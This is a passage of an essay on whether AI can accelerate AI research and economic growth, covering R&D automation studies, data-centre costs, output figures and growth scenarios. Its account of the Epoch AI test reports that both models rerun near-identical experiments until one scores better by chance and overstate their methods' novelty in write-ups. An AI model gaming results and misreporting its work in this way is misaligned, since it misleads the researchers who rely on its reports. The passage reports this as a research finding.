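In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI describe a test of AI on research that needs experiments. They asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a better way to train language models. Human researchers had recently published such a method, but neither model had seen it. Each model could use 3,000 hours on specialised chips.

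Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Owen and Bye accounted for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated how new and useful their methods were. Newer models that had probably read the human paper did better but still could not fully match the human method. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them.

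This was a single task based on a single paper, and the models tested were already out of date when the results appeared. A month later the evaluation group METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research there. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Depending on the method, the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central estimate.

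The two studies are compatible. Models that can't complete a research project alone may still save researchers a lot of time by writing code and running experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR gives AI too much of the credit. An idea for improving a model is no use until someone tests it on a lot of chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

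$$\text{progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing for experiments})^{0.45}$$

Labour here includes work by AI. If AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive and the company bought no more chips, progress would only double. But a company with more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more chips. When Tadepalli counts those extra chips separately, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If the formula is right, neither ideas nor chips alone limit AI research, since a little more of either would speed it up.

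Medicine depends on experiments even more. Suppose a country can run 100 drug trials a year and one in ten succeeds, giving 10 new drugs. If AI designs a million more candidates of the same quality, the country still gets 10 drugs, because it can't test the others. This is Weitzman's point about processing ideas. But if AI picks candidates well enough that two in ten succeed, the same trials yield 20 drugs. This suggests how Deutsch could answer Weitzman, since better knowledge produces more drugs from the same number of trials.

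### Chips, electricity and buildings

AI itself requires a lot of equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a data centre campus drawing 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs 41 billion dollars. About two thirds of the cost is computing equipment, and the rest is land, buildings and power supply. He finds that reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites have become as important to AI's expansion as better models and chips.

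He projects that American companies will complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032. Building that capacity and working on later projects would cost about 10.3 trillion dollars between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6 percent of American output each year. That is a larger share of the economy than went into building the canals, the railways or the electricity grid. Five large technology companies invested about 97 billion dollars in 2020 and more than 400 billion in 2025. He expects them to invest over 800 billion in 2026, which would be the first time they invested more than their operations brought in.

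*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that prices have risen for things data centres need, such as memory chips. We would expect this if these inputs are holding AI back.

None of this is a limit set by nature. Even 183 gigawatts is only about 1 percent of the power the world uses now, so waste heat isn't the difficulty. AI companies lack finished power stations, chip factories and cables, which take years to build even though people know how. Deutsch allowed for such a limit in his 2012 paper on constructor theory, when he wrote that fixed installations had so far limited wealth. His 2023 claim that knowledge is the only bottleneck fits the AI industry less well, because another power station would help, just as a more efficient algorithm would help by getting more out of the same chips.

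### AI in the output figures

If AI were already supplying the knowledge that economies lack, it might show up in national output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate the effect of the data centre boom. Building the data centres had raised output by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported and imports don't count towards American output. Including the extra spending by shareholders as the stock market rose brought the effect to about 0.6 percent.

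These figures measure spending on AI, not what using it adds to output. Furman left productivity gains out of the calculation and called the signs of them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also found AI's effect on productivity was small, and thought the recent rise in productivity probably had older causes.

This is weak evidence against Deutsch. Most of the Federal Reserve analysis dates from June 2026, before the big proofs, when most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Even a very useful discovery takes years to reach factories and hospitals. But the evidence does show that AI can get much better at some kinds of thinking without immediately changing growth, as the weak-link models predict.

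### How fast could industry double?

Forecasts for the next few decades differ widely. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments for growth about ten times faster than today's and judged it about as likely as not by the end of the century, provided AI can do nearly all the work that people do. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The post puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13 percent. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap to how seriously each side takes weak links.

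Erdil and Besiroglu reply that weak links still leave room for very large temporary gains, and the table of weak links supports them. If machines became unlimited at 95 percent of tasks over 20 years, output would grow by about 16 percent a year over that period with $\sigma$ at 0.5, and by nearly 7 percent with $\sigma$ at 0.3. Growth would then slow, but the economy would already be very different. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

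AI research may speed up sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration METR found keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Even if that happened, the economy would have to build things like factories, which take longer to copy than software.

Jones and Tonetti's figures allow a rough estimate of how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work, including making more machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy's capital is worth 2.5 years of output and that 5 percent of it wears out each year. With full automation, each dollar of capital would produce 40 cents of output a year, and growth would equal the share of output that people reinvest, times 0.4, minus 0.05.

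| Share of output reinvested | Growth per year | Doubling time | Doubling time if machines produce twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 23 years | 6 years |
| 50% | 15% | 4.6 years | 2 years |
| 80% | 27% | 2.6 years | 1.2 years |

At today's rate of investment, an economy run entirely by machines would grow no faster than the world economy has in recent decades. To grow explosively, it would have to reinvest most of its output or have much more productive machines. The last column shows why new ideas would still matter a lot in such an economy.

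The calculation is optimistic in one respect. The 40 cents includes what workers now contribute, so each dollar of capital would produce less unless the robots that replace them are cheap. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to open mines and get planning permission.

Growth this fast would also reach the physical limits much sooner. If energy use grew by 27 percent a year along with output, waste heat alone would warm Earth by about 6 degrees in roughly 24 years, rather than the 280 years it would take at Murphy's 2.3 percent.
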